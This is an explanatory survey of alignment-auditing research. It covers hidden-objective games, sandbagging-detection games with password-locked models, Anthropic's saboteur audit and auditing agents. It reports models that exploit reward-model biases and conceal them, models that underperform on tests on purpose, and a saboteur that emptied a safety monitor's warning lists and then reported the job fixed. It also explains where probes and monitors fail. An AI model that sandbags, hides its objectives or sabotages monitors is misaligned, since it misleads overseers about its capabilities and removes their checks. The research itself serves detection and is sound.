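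The increase is better evidence than the verses, because a model might write a few just from having read about them. But the increase might also have come from the model learning to follow any preference it reads about, whoever holds it. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this by showing models several news articles, one of which revealed a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points. They attributed the preference either to reward models or to someone else, such as a mathematician, and then asked the models about an unrelated article. Over the original model's training, the gap between its response to reward models' preferences and its response to others' grew by 11 percentage points.

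Lindsey and colleagues also used a tool related to the SAE to trace how features in one layer influence features in later layers. They found a feature that, in ordinary text, was active almost only on passages about the Oxford study or its biases. In chats, it was active in all 100 short exchanges they tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the chat format.

They then suppressed this and related features to see whether the behaviour depended on them. The probability of the extra verse fell from about 48% to 12%. In another example, a user asked for the top law schools. In 42% of continuations, the model told the user to call 9-1-1, a held-out bias for conversations that touch on law. Another 56% urged the user to vote, one of the trained biases. With the features suppressed, these figures fell to 6% and 0%.

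The chocolate bias depended less on the general objective. When a user asked for the best soup ingredient and the model answered "Chocolate", the answer came mostly from ordinary recipe features. The model had apparently learned this bias partly as a habit, so a trained bias alone would have been weak evidence of an objective. Lindsey and colleagues already knew the objective, so their results help explain how the model works but do not show that an auditor could have found the objective with the same method.

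### What the three wins show

To win, a team had to find the objective that explained the individual oddities. The three wins show that people can do this without being told the answer, at least with good access to the model and its data. How much the interpretability tools contributed is less clear.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the teams' successes largely to the training data, because the one team without access to it failed. This is plausible, since anyone who finds one of the invented documents has most of the answer. But one failure is weak evidence, because even if access had made no difference, there was a one in four chance that the one team to fail would be the team without it.

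Sam Marks, the lead author of the original study, also stressed the importance of the data in an exchange reposted on the forum LessWrong. In the game, semantic search, which finds text by meaning instead of exact wording, was a good alternative to interpretability tools. Marks took this as a sign that interpretability beats simpler methods on fewer tasks than he had thought. He estimated that perhaps only 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from finding problems that nobody anticipated, which was the teams' task in this game, so he did not conclude that interpretability has little value.

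Some of the winning teams used interpretability tools productively, but the SAE in the game had an advantage because its training text included the invented documents. SAEs tend to learn features for topics that appear often in their training text, so this one could learn a feature for reward-model biases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that such an SAE may mainly be a complicated way to search the training data for incriminating text.

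Experiments with AI agents on the same model support this concern. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents could find the objective with an SAE trained on the model's own data, but not with one whose training text lacked the invented documents. They then trained their own SAE on generic text. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but the agents found none for the idea of a reward-model bias. An auditor without the developer's data could build only this weaker kind of SAE.

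An NLA seems to depend less on the data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained theirs on generic text too, yet agents could use it to find the objective without seeing any of the model's training data. The NLA started as a copy of the flawed model, so it probably inherited what that model learned from the documents. An outside auditor could do the same only with access to the model's weights.

The game also had too few teams to give a reliable success rate. With three wins out of four, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 19% to 99%. No one can calculate how much the SAE helped, because the winning teams had the training data too. Running the game again with more people would be difficult. Bricken and colleagues point out that human auditors cannot replay a game once they know the answer, and that there are too few experts to recruit enough new ones. Bricken's team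 used AI agents instead, which won 13% of the time when working alone and 42% when many worked in parallel and pooled their findings.

The game had only one model, and the teams knew that something was wrong with it, so they could keep searching until they found the problem. In the later game by Treutlein and colleagues, two of the models were harmless, so the auditor also had to decide whether a model had a problem at all.

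### An open copy of the model

In December 2025, Sheshadri and colleagues released their copy of the model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, so that anyone could test auditing methods on it. They reused the invented documents but simplified the second stage by using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. They collected six answers for each prompt, counted how many biases each answer exploited, and paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest.

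DPO made the model exploit both the trained and the held-out biases more often. When the researchers instead trained it only to imitate the high-scoring answers, it exploited the trained biases more often than it had after training on the documents, but the held-out ones less often. They suspect that some training examples did not exploit a held-out bias where they could have. Imitation would teach the model to do the same, whereas DPO trains it only on the difference between the two answers in a pair.

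Even with DPO, the copy did worse than the original on the news-article test. It followed preferences attributed to reward models only slightly more often than other preferences, and the difference could be due to chance. The evidence for a general objective is therefore stronger for the original model.

But the copy was better at hiding its objective. After each stage of training, Sheshadri and colleagues had Claude interrogate the model in 100 three-turn conversations, and the model almost stopped confessing after the last stage. Letting Claude write the start of the model's replies made little difference. In one conversation, the model gave the efficiency of photosynthesis as both 3.5% and odds of 1:28. When asked why, the model from before the last stage attributed this to a bias in reward models and cited the Oxford study. The finished model answered that odds were a helpful way to express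 probabilities.

Two less direct attacks had worked on the original model. User persona sampling, in which the model writes the user's next message, revealed information about the biases 1.2% of the time. Third-person sampling, in which the model continues a passage about "the assistant" outside the chat format, did so 11.4% of the time. Even at the lower rate, an auditor who drew 100 samples would have about a 70% chance of seeing at least one leak.

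Both attacks also worked on the copy until it was trained against confessing, and then they almost never worked. A team that relied on them could therefore have succeeded with the original and failed with a model made in nearly the same way. Third-person sampling may also require some earlier investigation. In the researchers' example, the passage already mentions that the assistant puts chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong, and the model has to complete the explanation.

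Sheshadri and colleagues had more success with an SAE from the company Goodfire, which had not been trained on the invented documents. They added up each feature's activation on the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn, across all the prompts from the DPO stage, and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One was the feature described earlier, which was active when the model exploited its biases. It was also active when the invented documents mentioned the Oxford study, which suggests that the model had linked its odd behaviour to the documents it had been trained on.

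This is encouraging for outsiders, because the SAE was a standard one. But the researchers knew the objective and used prompts from the model's own training. An auditor would have had to pick this feature out of the 20. Some of the text the feature responded to in the original Llama model was about machine learning, which might have been a clue. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test whether a human team would have followed it up.

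### Outside researchers and the open copy

Since the release, researchers outside Anthropic have used the copy to test tools they built themselves. They had not trained the model, but they knew its hidden objective.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compared it with the ordinary Llama model from which it was made. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. For each token *v* after a text *x*, they calculated

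Δ(*v*, *x*) = score from the flawed model − score from the ordinary model

They recommend doing this at 30 positions in each of 1,000 unrelated texts. The method lists the 100 tokens whose scores have risen most at each position, and then ranks tokens by how many of these lists they appear on.

For the copy, the top four tokens were variants of "AI", the fifth was the programming language "Kotlin", and the eighth was "chocolate". Kocher and colleagues could link the top tokens to at least a third of the 52 biases. When they used Spanish or multilingual texts, the method also found colour words, which matched a held-out bias towards Spanish answers that mention a colour.

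They made these links with the list of biases in front of them. An auditor who saw "Kotlin" would know where to look, but not that the model avoided a particular feature of the language. The method also needs a copy of the model from before the flawed training, much as the two best entries in the 2024 image-classifier contest needed a clean network. Kocher and colleagues expect their lists to give auditors a head start, and note that not every team in the original game succeeded, even after tens of researcher-hours. They tested the lists with an AI agent on other models, but not with human auditors.

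In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) tried to make the model report its own behaviour. They trained a small set of extra weights to act as a second, "honest" persona. They switch these weights on only after the model has answered, and the persona then reviews the answer and marks it as a pass or a fail. None of the persona's training examples involved the invented biases.

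| Reviewer | Flagged answers that exploited a bias | Passed clean answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed model, without the persona | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Flawed model, with the honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The ordinary Llama model had no information about the biases, so nearly half of the bad answers must have looked suspicious from the text alone. The persona caught most of the others and often named the bias responsible in its written reviews. The results may be slightly inflated, because Dietz and colleagues tried two to four versions of the review instruction for each set-up and reported the best.

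The persona also wrongly flagged about one clean answer in 21. If it made mistakes at the same rate on a harmless model, an auditor who checked 200 answers would get about nine flags and would have to work out that all of them were false.

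## Human teams telling flawed models from harmless ones

An auditor may mistake a harmless model for a flawed one. Nobody could make this mistake in the hidden-objective game because its only model was flawed. In December 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and the research organisation FAR.AI published an auditing game that counted such mistakes. A blue team had to tell two flawed models from three harmless ones. It classified one of the five correctly, and two after a second phase with more time and access. In January 2026, Anthropic published a similar game in which one auditor classified five out of five correctly within two hours, but Anthropic had not trained its flawed models to hide anything.

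### Five models, two of them sandbagging

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. Developers and governments test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and choose safeguards based on the results. If a model sandbags, its developer may release it with too few safeguards.

Taylor and colleagues, who ran the game, used password-locked models as stand-ins for sandbagging ones. The password lets the red team prove that a model is hiding an ability and has not lost it. Under the rules, a sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password on at least one task. A harmless model could score no more than five points below the model the red team made it from.

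| Model | What it does | Feature that might mislead an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Harmless | Overuses double negatives and repeats the options in multiple-choice questions |
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | None added |
| Maple | Harmless | Occasionally reasons in Chinese, Greek or Arabic |
| Oak | Sandbags only on hacking puzzles that require tools | Same habits as Baobab |
| Yew | Harmless | A small model padded with 300 layers that do nothing |

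The red team trained both sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like genuine mistakes. The team could not train a model directly against white-box detectors, but it could add behaviors that it expected to confuse them.

The blue team had three or four members, who were outsiders only in that they had not trained the models. They had the models' full weights, had prepared most of their methods before the game began, and knew what kind of flaw to look for. In a separate commentary on the game, Taylor and Bloom distinguish this task from finding a hidden objective, where a team has to choose among many possible hypotheses. The blue team had to weigh the evidence for and against one hypothesis that everybody knew in advance.

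The red team chose five tasks: reasoning problems, programming, difficult science questions, hacking puzzles, and tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. The blue team could compare each model with a trusted reference, Llama 3.1 8B, but not with the other four models, because a real auditor often has only one model to examine.

To win, the team had to state a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% for each sandbagger and at most 50% for each harmless model. It also had to support every accusation with evidence that a referee rated at least 4 out of 7 for legibility, so a lucky guess would not count. Taylor and colleagues do not report the referee's ratings, but the team's probabilities alone meant that it lost.

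The first phase allowed 160 person-hours, or 32 for each model. The second added 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. The team did not learn its first-phase results before the second phase began.

### The verdicts

| Model | Truth | Credence after phase one | Credence after phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
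| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

After phase one, the team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Cedar was the model that sandbagged most broadly.

Most of the team's accusations were wrong, which matters to a developer deciding how far to trust one. In phase one, the team flagged four models, but only Oak was sandbagging. In phase two, it flagged three, and only Cedar was sandbagging.

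share of flagged models that were sandbagging = 1/4 = 25% in phase one, and 1/3 ≈ 33% in phase two

Two of the five models were flawed, a base rate of 40%. If someone had picked the same number of models at random, an average of 40% of those picks would have been flawed. Calling every model harmless would have classified three of the five correctly.

Five models are too few to show that the investigation made the team's judgments worse. Someone picking four of the five at random would include only one of the two sandbaggers 40% of the time, and someone picking three would include at most one 70% of the time. But the results give no sign that the team's accusations were better than chance.

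Even the correct verdict on Oak in phase one rested largely on a mistake. The team put 92% on Oak sandbagging on the reasoning problems, where Oak was not, and 75% on the hacking puzzles, where it was. Across all the models in phase one, the team gave a credence of 75% or more to seven combinations of model and task, and one of the seven was correct. In phase two, three of eight were correct. Since only 4 of the 21 combinations involved sandbagging by the game's definition, phase two was a real improvement for individual tasks, although all three correct answers concerned Cedar.

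Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its credences to meet the thresholds for winning, so the credences are not a good guide to how sure the team felt.

### Reading transcripts and changing prompts

Reading transcripts had worked in an easier trial game, in which the blue team had 40 person-hours and the harmless models were unmodified, with no misleading habits. The red team had made one of the two sandbaggers, Tarun, from the outputs of a model instructed to make mistakes. Tarun made errors that looked intentional, such as rounding to one decimal place when the question asked for two and dropping the last row of a table. The blue team's credence that Tarun was sandbagging was 91%. Its credence was only 49% for the other sandbagger, Beren, which imitated weaker models.

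In the trial, the team searched transcripts with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to find passages matching a description. Docent returned the most hits for a harmless model, which repeatedly left curly brackets unclosed. The team avoided a false alarm because its members read the passages instead of counting them.

In the final game, nobody found a suspicious transcript from Cedar. The team's automated scanners had caught 84% of cases in tests on models instructed to sandbag. Cedar, however, made the ordinary mistakes of a weaker model. But the harmless models looked strange. An AI agent comparing transcripts argued that Baobab's 49.9% science score was so close to 50% that the model might have aimed for it.

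Yew is the clearest false alarm, because it was the team's own trusted reference model with extra layers that did not change its calculation. The team found it suspicious that Yew repeated commands that had already failed, and put the probability that it was flawed at 95%. The extra layers had raised its size to 73 billion parameters, and the team expected a model that large to do better than one with 8 billion.

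The team also found that in one of 3,200 games of tic-tac-toe, Maple took on the character of a captive called Stein, who threatened to escape and hunt down his captor. The red team had missed this. Taylor and colleagues concede that Maple may not deserve the label "harmless", but the team was wrong to accuse it of sandbagging.

The team reached most of its phase-one verdicts by trying different prompts. It tested 16 extra instructions on every model, including psalms, appeals to try harder and orders to do badly. It reasoned that a psalm should not help an honest model with its programming, so an improvement would suggest hidden ability. But harmless models sometimes improved too, and different models responded to different prompts. Cedar improved less than Yew or the reference.

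Maple won or drew 5% of its tic-tac-toe games, then 48% after the team showed it a transcript of a successful game. The team took this improvement as strong evidence of sandbagging, but the opponent always played the same way, so Maple could succeed by copying the moves. Testing the reference model could not have revealed this effect, because that model already succeeded in 97% of games.

Questioning the models directly worked no better. The team chatted with the models, tried to jailbreak them and had them write the user's next message, but the sandbaggers did not incriminate themselves more often than the others. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, later asked several models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama 3.1 8B, the harmless reference, falsely confessed on six of them, and the original Llama 3.3 70B, from which the red team had made both sandbaggers, falsely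 confessed on three.

*AuditBench* contrasts the failure of black-box access here with the three wins out of four in the hidden-objective game. One difficulty was that the blue team had only one harmless model for comparison and could not tell how much harmless models vary. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes an audit with a much larger comparison group. The audit measures how well a model's passes and failures fit the pattern expected of a genuine model, and sets the threshold so that it would flag 10% of 171 genuine models. At that rate, three harmless models would produce 0.3 false alarms on average, whereas the blue team raised three.

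When the model had plain instructions to sandbag, that test flagged 10 of 11 runs in which the model underperformed on targeted questions, but only 2 of 11 in which it underperformed uniformly. When the instructions gave the model an incentive, the test flagged 7 of 10 uniform runs. The test might miss a model such as Cedar, because Cedar imitates the failures of a genuine model.

### What the deception probes got right and wrong

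The deception probes came closest to the correct answer in phase one. To train these linear probes, the blue team told each model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person and paired the instruction with true and false statements. The team left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe would mainly learn the intention to deceive rather than the falsehood itself.

The team ran the probes on the models' test answers, averaged the scores over all tokens, and compared the result with a baseline:

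elevation = average score on test answers − average score on harmless chats

Cedar's probe scores were clearly elevated on many tasks at both layers the team examined. No other model showed such a consistent pattern. After the game, the researchers found that Cedar's scores were higher when it was sandbagging than when they supplied the password. This remained true when they controlled for whether its answers were correct, so the probe was not merely detecting errors. They are still puzzled that the scores in tic-tac-toe tended to be higher when Cedar played well than when it blundered.

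Baobab's double negatives and repeated options also raised its probe scores. The red team chose these habits because it had seen deception probes react to such text before. It suspected that probes react similarly to double negatives and denials. Copying out the wrong options before rejecting them may have a similar effect, because the model is writing statements that it treats as false. Because the scores were averaged over tokens, a habit that appears in most answers can raise the score for a whole task. The blue team could see which words raised the scores, but it had no way to remove their effect and examine what was left.

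The final-layer probe failed completely on Oak, which had the same habits. The probe's scores followed no interpretable pattern and were no higher when Oak was sandbagging than when it had its password. Taylor and Bloom say they do not understand why the habits seemed to break the probe on Oak but caused only false alarms on the other model. Oak may also have been a poor target for a lie detector, because it failed the hacking puzzles mainly by writing faulty commands, which does not require a false statement.

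The blue team's predictions would have been somewhat better if it had relied on the probes. Taylor and colleagues attribute its reluctance to problems with legibility, calibration and validation.

Evidence is legible if another person can see why it supports the accusation. A program that drops the last row of a table for no reason is legible, because a referee can read it and recognise the mistake. A raised probe score is less legible, because it is an average of thousands of numbers and the referee has to trust that it measures deception. The researchers later concluded that looking more closely at which tokens raised the score could have made the team more confident, but would probably not have produced indisputable evidence.

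Calibration means knowing what score a harmless model would get. The team based its baseline on a few simple chats, such as a question about the capital of France. Maple's test answers scored higher than these chats, which made the team more suspicious of it. When the researchers later used a larger and more varied set of chats, the difference disappeared. Even a better baseline can still miss a model that also deceives in ordinary chats, because its baseline would be high and its test scores would look normal.

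Validating a probe means checking that it detects deception in the particular model under investigation. The team tried the probes on 53 invented conversations and on models that it had told to sandbag. In the second check, the scores for Oak did not rise as they should have, so the team rightly discarded that probe. But a model that sandbags on instruction may differ internally from one that learned to do it in training, so passing this check could not prove that a probe worked on Cedar.

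Later work gives the team's caution some support. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the published probe that the blue team had used as its guide and found an apparent error in how the released code set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the share of deceptive answers the probe caught in one test from 96% to 73.2%. The error probably did not directly affect the blue team's results, because the team judged scores against a baseline and did not count answers above that threshold.

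Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something and kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning clearly showed that it knew the hidden fact. On these models, the probe's median balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers, was 0.52, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Its AUROC was 0.75, so its scores did contain some information, but the threshold was in the wrong place. An auditor with one unfamiliar model would have the same difficulty setting the threshold.

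### Training the models to reveal what they could do

In phase two, the blue team looked for a question that a model usually failed but the stronger Claude Opus 4 usually answered correctly. The team trained the model repeatedly on one correct solution to that question, then retested it on the whole task. A single example should not teach a model much, so a large improvement would suggest that the model already had the ability.

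| Model and task | Before | After one example | Was it sandbagging? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, reasoning | 75% | 92% | Yes |
| Cedar, science | 37% | 54% | By 8 points, below the game's threshold |
| Oak, hacking puzzles (tested after the game) | 28% | 64% | Yes |
| Baobab, science | 55% | 65% | No |
| Maple, reasoning | 91% | 91% | No |
| Reference model, reasoning | 61% | 71% | No |

Cedar improved on one task after another, and the team raised its credence that the model was flawed from 25% to 96%. Maple improved little on the tasks the team tested, so the team lowered its credence to 49%. The team still suspected Baobab because it gained 10 points, although harmless models can gain that much, as the reference model did. The method also inflates the gains slightly, because the team saved several versions of each model during training and counted the best.

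The team failed to identify Oak as a sandbagger because it ran out of time. It had not prepared any training for tasks that require tools, so it trained Oak on reasoning and programming and checked whether Oak improved on the hacking puzzles. Oak did not, and the team lowered its credence that Oak was sandbagging from 93% to 49%. Oak sandbagged only on the puzzles, and training on other tasks did not undo that. The researchers later trained Oak on one solved puzzle and saw the large gain in the table, which they believe would have persuaded the team. The gain also overstated how much Oak had been underperforming, since Oak scored only 41% with its password.

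The team also did not have time to train Yew. In later tests, Yew improved only modestly on three of its four tasks and not at all on programming. The researchers think the team would have become less suspicious if it had seen these results.

Training on one task and testing on another worked better for Cedar, which sandbagged broadly. Training it on one science solution raised its score on the hacking puzzles by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41. But training on a programming example also raised the harmless reference model's reasoning score by about 10 points, so such transfer did not prove sandbagging. In earlier research, training models to stop refusing harmful requests had exposed password-locked models. When the team tried this, the sandbaggers did not improve, and most scores fell.

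Training on one example restored both sandbaggers' full performance on the tasks they were underperforming. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use training to remove possible sandbagging before measuring a model's abilities. Removal is easier than detection because training does no harm if it also improves an innocent model. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that detection still matters because sandbagging could be a sign of other deception. It also notes that the more promising methods need deeper access than outside evaluators often get.

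### What the researchers tried after the game

The blue team did not use SAEs, train probes specifically on sandbagging, or inject noise into the models. The researchers tried all three after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging. They do not treat the results as strong evidence that the team could have won.

They trained the sandbagging probes on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to school mathematics problems, having told the model either to do its best or to do badly. The results resembled those of the deception probes. Scores rose for Cedar on the hacking puzzles and tic-tac-toe but not on the reasoning problems, and the probes did not catch Oak.

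Fuzzing adds random noise to a model's weights, in the hope of disrupting whatever causes it to underperform. The researchers measured the improvement as

ξ = best accuracy at any noise level ÷ average accuracy without noise

The ratio ξ averaged 1.094 on tasks where Cedar and Oak were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they were performing well. For models that had merely been told to sandbag, it was typically about 2. A ratio slightly above 1 is weak evidence of sandbagging, because the best of many runs will usually beat the average by chance. The improvement also tended to be larger when a model had fallen further below its original version's performance, whether or not the researchers supplied the password. Fuzzing therefore seemed to detect lost performance in general, including losses that the red team's training had caused by accident.

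The researchers used the same Goodfire SAE as in the work on the open hidden-objective model. They ran 100 harmless prompts through Cedar and recorded the ten most active features for each. A feature labelled as explaining a programming error was among the ten for every prompt. Features for cautious wording were common in both sandbaggers, and one for rejecting a user's request was common in Oak.

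An auditor might well find this list suspicious, even though some of the labels seem not to fit. The second most common feature in Cedar, for example, was labelled as Indonesian and Malay grammar. On the game's tests, the strongest feature in ordinary Llama 3.3 70B was one for refusing unethical requests, although that model refused nothing. An auditor could easily have accused it too. The researchers could not count false alarms because they had no matching SAE for Baobab, Maple or Yew. They disagreed about how much SAEs would have helped. Taylor and Bloom are optimistic about both SAEs and probes, and think the schedule left too little time to explore them.

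### Anthropic's three overt saboteurs

Treutlein and colleagues tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic carries out before it releases a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They trained one on examples of blatant sabotage and the other two mainly on subtler examples. The two harmless models were a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal systems, and a copy of it trained further on documents about how Claude should behave.

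The auditor, Sam Bowman, used no white-box tools. An automated agent called Petri first tested the models in invented situations. It produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions, along with scores and a summary report for each model. Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to read the results.

He found several clear examples of sabotage by each of the three saboteurs. In one transcript, an engineer asked the model to repair a crashing program that watched for dangerous AI behaviour. The model replaced the program's lists of warning signs with empty lists and reported that it had fixed the problem. Another saboteur's private reasoning mentioned its hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic.

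Bowman also saw a troubling transcript from one of the harmless models, which had given a false report when it was supposed to be monitoring another system. He looked for more examples of clear sabotage but could not confirm any, so he kept his credence that the model was flawed below 50%. The blue team in the sandbagging game had no such simple rule for deciding when an oddity was evidence of sandbagging.

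### How averaging hid the evidence

Without Bowman, the audit would have caught only the blatant saboteur. The agent did not report sabotage by the other two in its summary, and their average scores were no worse than the harmless models'.

The agent's notes on individual transcripts almost always identified the sabotage correctly. But it had to condense thousands of transcripts into one report, and the few serious incidents got lost among many cases of minor misbehaviour, which appeared even in the harmless models' transcripts.

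Some invented numbers show how easily this can happen. Suppose that an agent scores 2,000 transcripts from 1 to 10 for bad behaviour, and a harmless model averages 3. A saboteur behaves in the same way except in ten transcripts, each of which scores 10 instead of 3. Its average rises by

10 × (10 − 3) / 2,000 = 0.035

Nobody would notice the difference between 3 and 3.035, but an auditor who sorts the transcripts by score will find the ten incidents near the top of the list. Bowman worked in much this way, reading the transcripts with high scores for concerning behaviour. A score for unprompted bizarre behaviour was especially useful.

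The choice of comparison also mattered. The ordinary released version of Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much less than all five models in the game. Treutlein and colleagues say that the agent's scores would have exposed all three saboteurs if the harmless models had behaved as well as that version. But compared with the released version, the two harmless models would also have looked suspicious.

None of Cedar's transcripts was incriminating, so sorting them would not have exposed it. The evidence was in its overall performance, which resembled that of an honest but weaker model. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that auditors might need to study such overall patterns to catch subtle sandbagging, and that they have not seen their agents do this effectively with their existing tools.

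### How close the planted flaws are to real ones

Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's game was easy in several respects. The models sometimes sabotaged openly, and they also sabotaged some programming work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to see sabotage. Some incriminating statements appeared only when the agent wrote the start of the model's reply or read its private reasoning, and these methods may work only because of how Anthropic trained the saboteurs. A model that recognised the audit could also have behaved well until it was over. The result comes from one auditor and five related models.

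The password-locked models in the sandbagging game, Cedar and Oak, may be harder to catch than real sandbaggers. The red team built the policy directly into them, so they did not need to work out when or how to underperform. A real sandbagger probably would, and an auditor might find its plans in its written reasoning. Cedar and Oak may also not know that they are sandbagging, which would leave an auditor fewer confessions or signs of deceptive intent to find. Cooney and colleagues point out that nobody verified what the game's models believed, and suggest that such models may simply have learned a reflex.

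Tarun, the sandbagger in the trial game, offers weak evidence for this view. It had learned from a model that had been told to fail, so it may have had a clearer idea of what it was doing, and it was easier to catch. The red team made another model of this kind, Willow, and then trained away the obvious signs, but it was not ready in time for the game.

On the other hand, password-locked models may be easier to expose by training than models that sandbag in pursuit of a goal. One solved example was enough to undo the lock, but a model with a goal might perform well whenever it detects signs of training and still hold back elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that their most successful method would work as well on a real sandbagger.

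The conditions of the game also contributed to the blue team's poor score. The team had to divide its time among many methods, and the red team had chosen the harmless models' behaviors to cause confusion. Some of those models may have been performing below their best before anyone altered them, which would make their gains from training look suspicious. Taylor and colleagues do not offer a detection rate for any of the tools, given that the two games involved ten models in total and one final blue team, and every sandbagger was made from the same Llama model.

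## AI agents looking for one hidden objective or secret

Few people have played these auditing games, because skilled auditors are scarce and nobody can replay a game after learning its answer. Since 2025, researchers have therefore also given such games to AI agents. An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses a tool, reads the output and decides what to try next.

### The case for agents and the case against

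An agent can begin the same investigation hundreds of times with no memory of earlier attempts, so researchers can change only the tools and measure how much the success rate changes. A study needs roughly 170 attempts with each set of tools to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a success rate of 13% from one of 25%, and nobody could recruit that many expert teams. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, suggests defining an auditing researcher's job as building tools that raise agents' success rates on a standard set of games.

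The main objection is that a tool that helps an agent may not help a person. Anthropic acknowledges that its agents sometimes fail in ways a person would not, such as losing track of a long investigation, and that this limits what can be learned about human auditors from the agents' results. In a comment on Marks's proposal, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt adds that a tool might help an agent mainly by saving it effort or pointing out something it would have missed, while people might gain little from the same tool because they could work harder instead. An agent can also read thousands of feature labels, which would exhaust a person.

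Fabien Roger, a co-author of the original hidden-objective study, doubts that agents matter much yet. Roger expects most methods to succeed either almost always or almost never on a given model organism, so researchers can see what works by trying the methods themselves. Marks replied that only agents make a game repeatable, so that one researcher can run it several times during a project. So far, agents with the better tools have succeeded between 12% and 42% of the time, which does not fit Roger's expectation well.

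Direct comparisons between people and agents are rare. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared them on a smaller task, explaining what SAE features respond to. The human experts could test prompts and steer the model, but their explanations scored 58%, compared with 82% for an agent and 84% for a simpler automated method. Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect the scoring method limits how high anyone can score. An audit also requires deciding which features matter, which this task did not test.

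Agents can also assist human auditors. In Treutlein and colleagues' saboteur game, an agent collected the transcripts and a person judged them. Together they caught two saboteurs that the agent's summary had missed.

### Anthropic's investigator agent

In July 2025, Anthropic tested an investigator agent on the hidden-objective game. The agent had to identify the root cause of a model's misbehaviour and the specific behaviours that followed from it. Like an insider, it could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, but it had not trained the model or built the tools.

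A single agent run found the root cause 13% of the time. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* gives a range of 10–13%. Three of the four human teams had succeeded, but each team combined the work of several people.

The agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. To counter this, Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had an outer loop combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Extra attempts alone could explain the gain. If four independent runs each have a 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

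1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 43%

The outer loop still had to pick out the right explanation from the wrong ones, as a human auditor would with conflicting reports.

Anthropic published the transcript of one winning run, which lasted about 780 turns and did not use an SAE. By turn 30, the agent had blamed a commercial bias from reward-model training. It corrected itself only at turn 132, after a search of the training data turned up the invented Oxford study. Over almost 650 more turns, it found odd behaviour in conversations about beekeeping, sewing and coin collecting. The agent concluded, with 95% confidence, that the training data contained coordinated fabrications across many fields. But the odd behaviour could also have come from a model applying biases it had already learned to new subjects.

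The agent's final report lists 139 behaviours, but the invented documents described only 52 biases, so at least 87 entries must be duplicates, side effects or false alarms. Some, such as giving several examples when one would do, are common in ordinary language models. A developer who received this report would have the right lead but would still have a lot to check.

Across many runs, interpretability tools and semantic search improved the success rate most. In one run, an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, which the agent then confirmed by chatting with the model. But as in the human game, the SAE that helped had been trained on text that included the invented documents.

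The researchers also used this game to develop the agent, so the 13% may be too high. Marks says they had no other good test for open-ended audits, partly because building the original model had taken 8–12 person-months. He adds that most of the work in an audit is forming the right hypothesis. A developer who knows the answer can therefore easily write instructions that nudge the agent towards it. Anthropic took precautions against this but still warns that the results may be unrepresentative.

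### Training a natural-language autoencoder

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same game to test natural-language autoencoders (NLAs). An NLA has a verbaliser, which describes activations in words, and a reconstructor, which rebuilds the activations from those descriptions. Both begin as copies of the target model, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from.

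The copies need training before they can do these jobs, because a verbaliser that has never received an activation in place of a word produces nonsense. The researchers cut off ordinary texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cut. They trained the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This first stage shapes the style of all later descriptions, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it introduces unknown biases.

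The main stage then repeats four steps:

1. Collect a batch of activations *h* from the target model as it processes text.
2. Have the verbaliser write a description *z* of each one.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description back into an activation, *R*(*z*).
4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to a small error.

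Training minimises the average squared error:

*L* = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

To make the result easier to interpret, the researchers compare this error with the error from always guessing the mean activation *h̄*:

share of variance recovered = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Always guessing the mean scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The first stage typically reaches 0.3–0.4, about half the score of the finished NLAs. A further penalty discourages the verbaliser from moving too far from its starting point. Without the first stage, the output of some early runs became garbled even as reconstruction improved.

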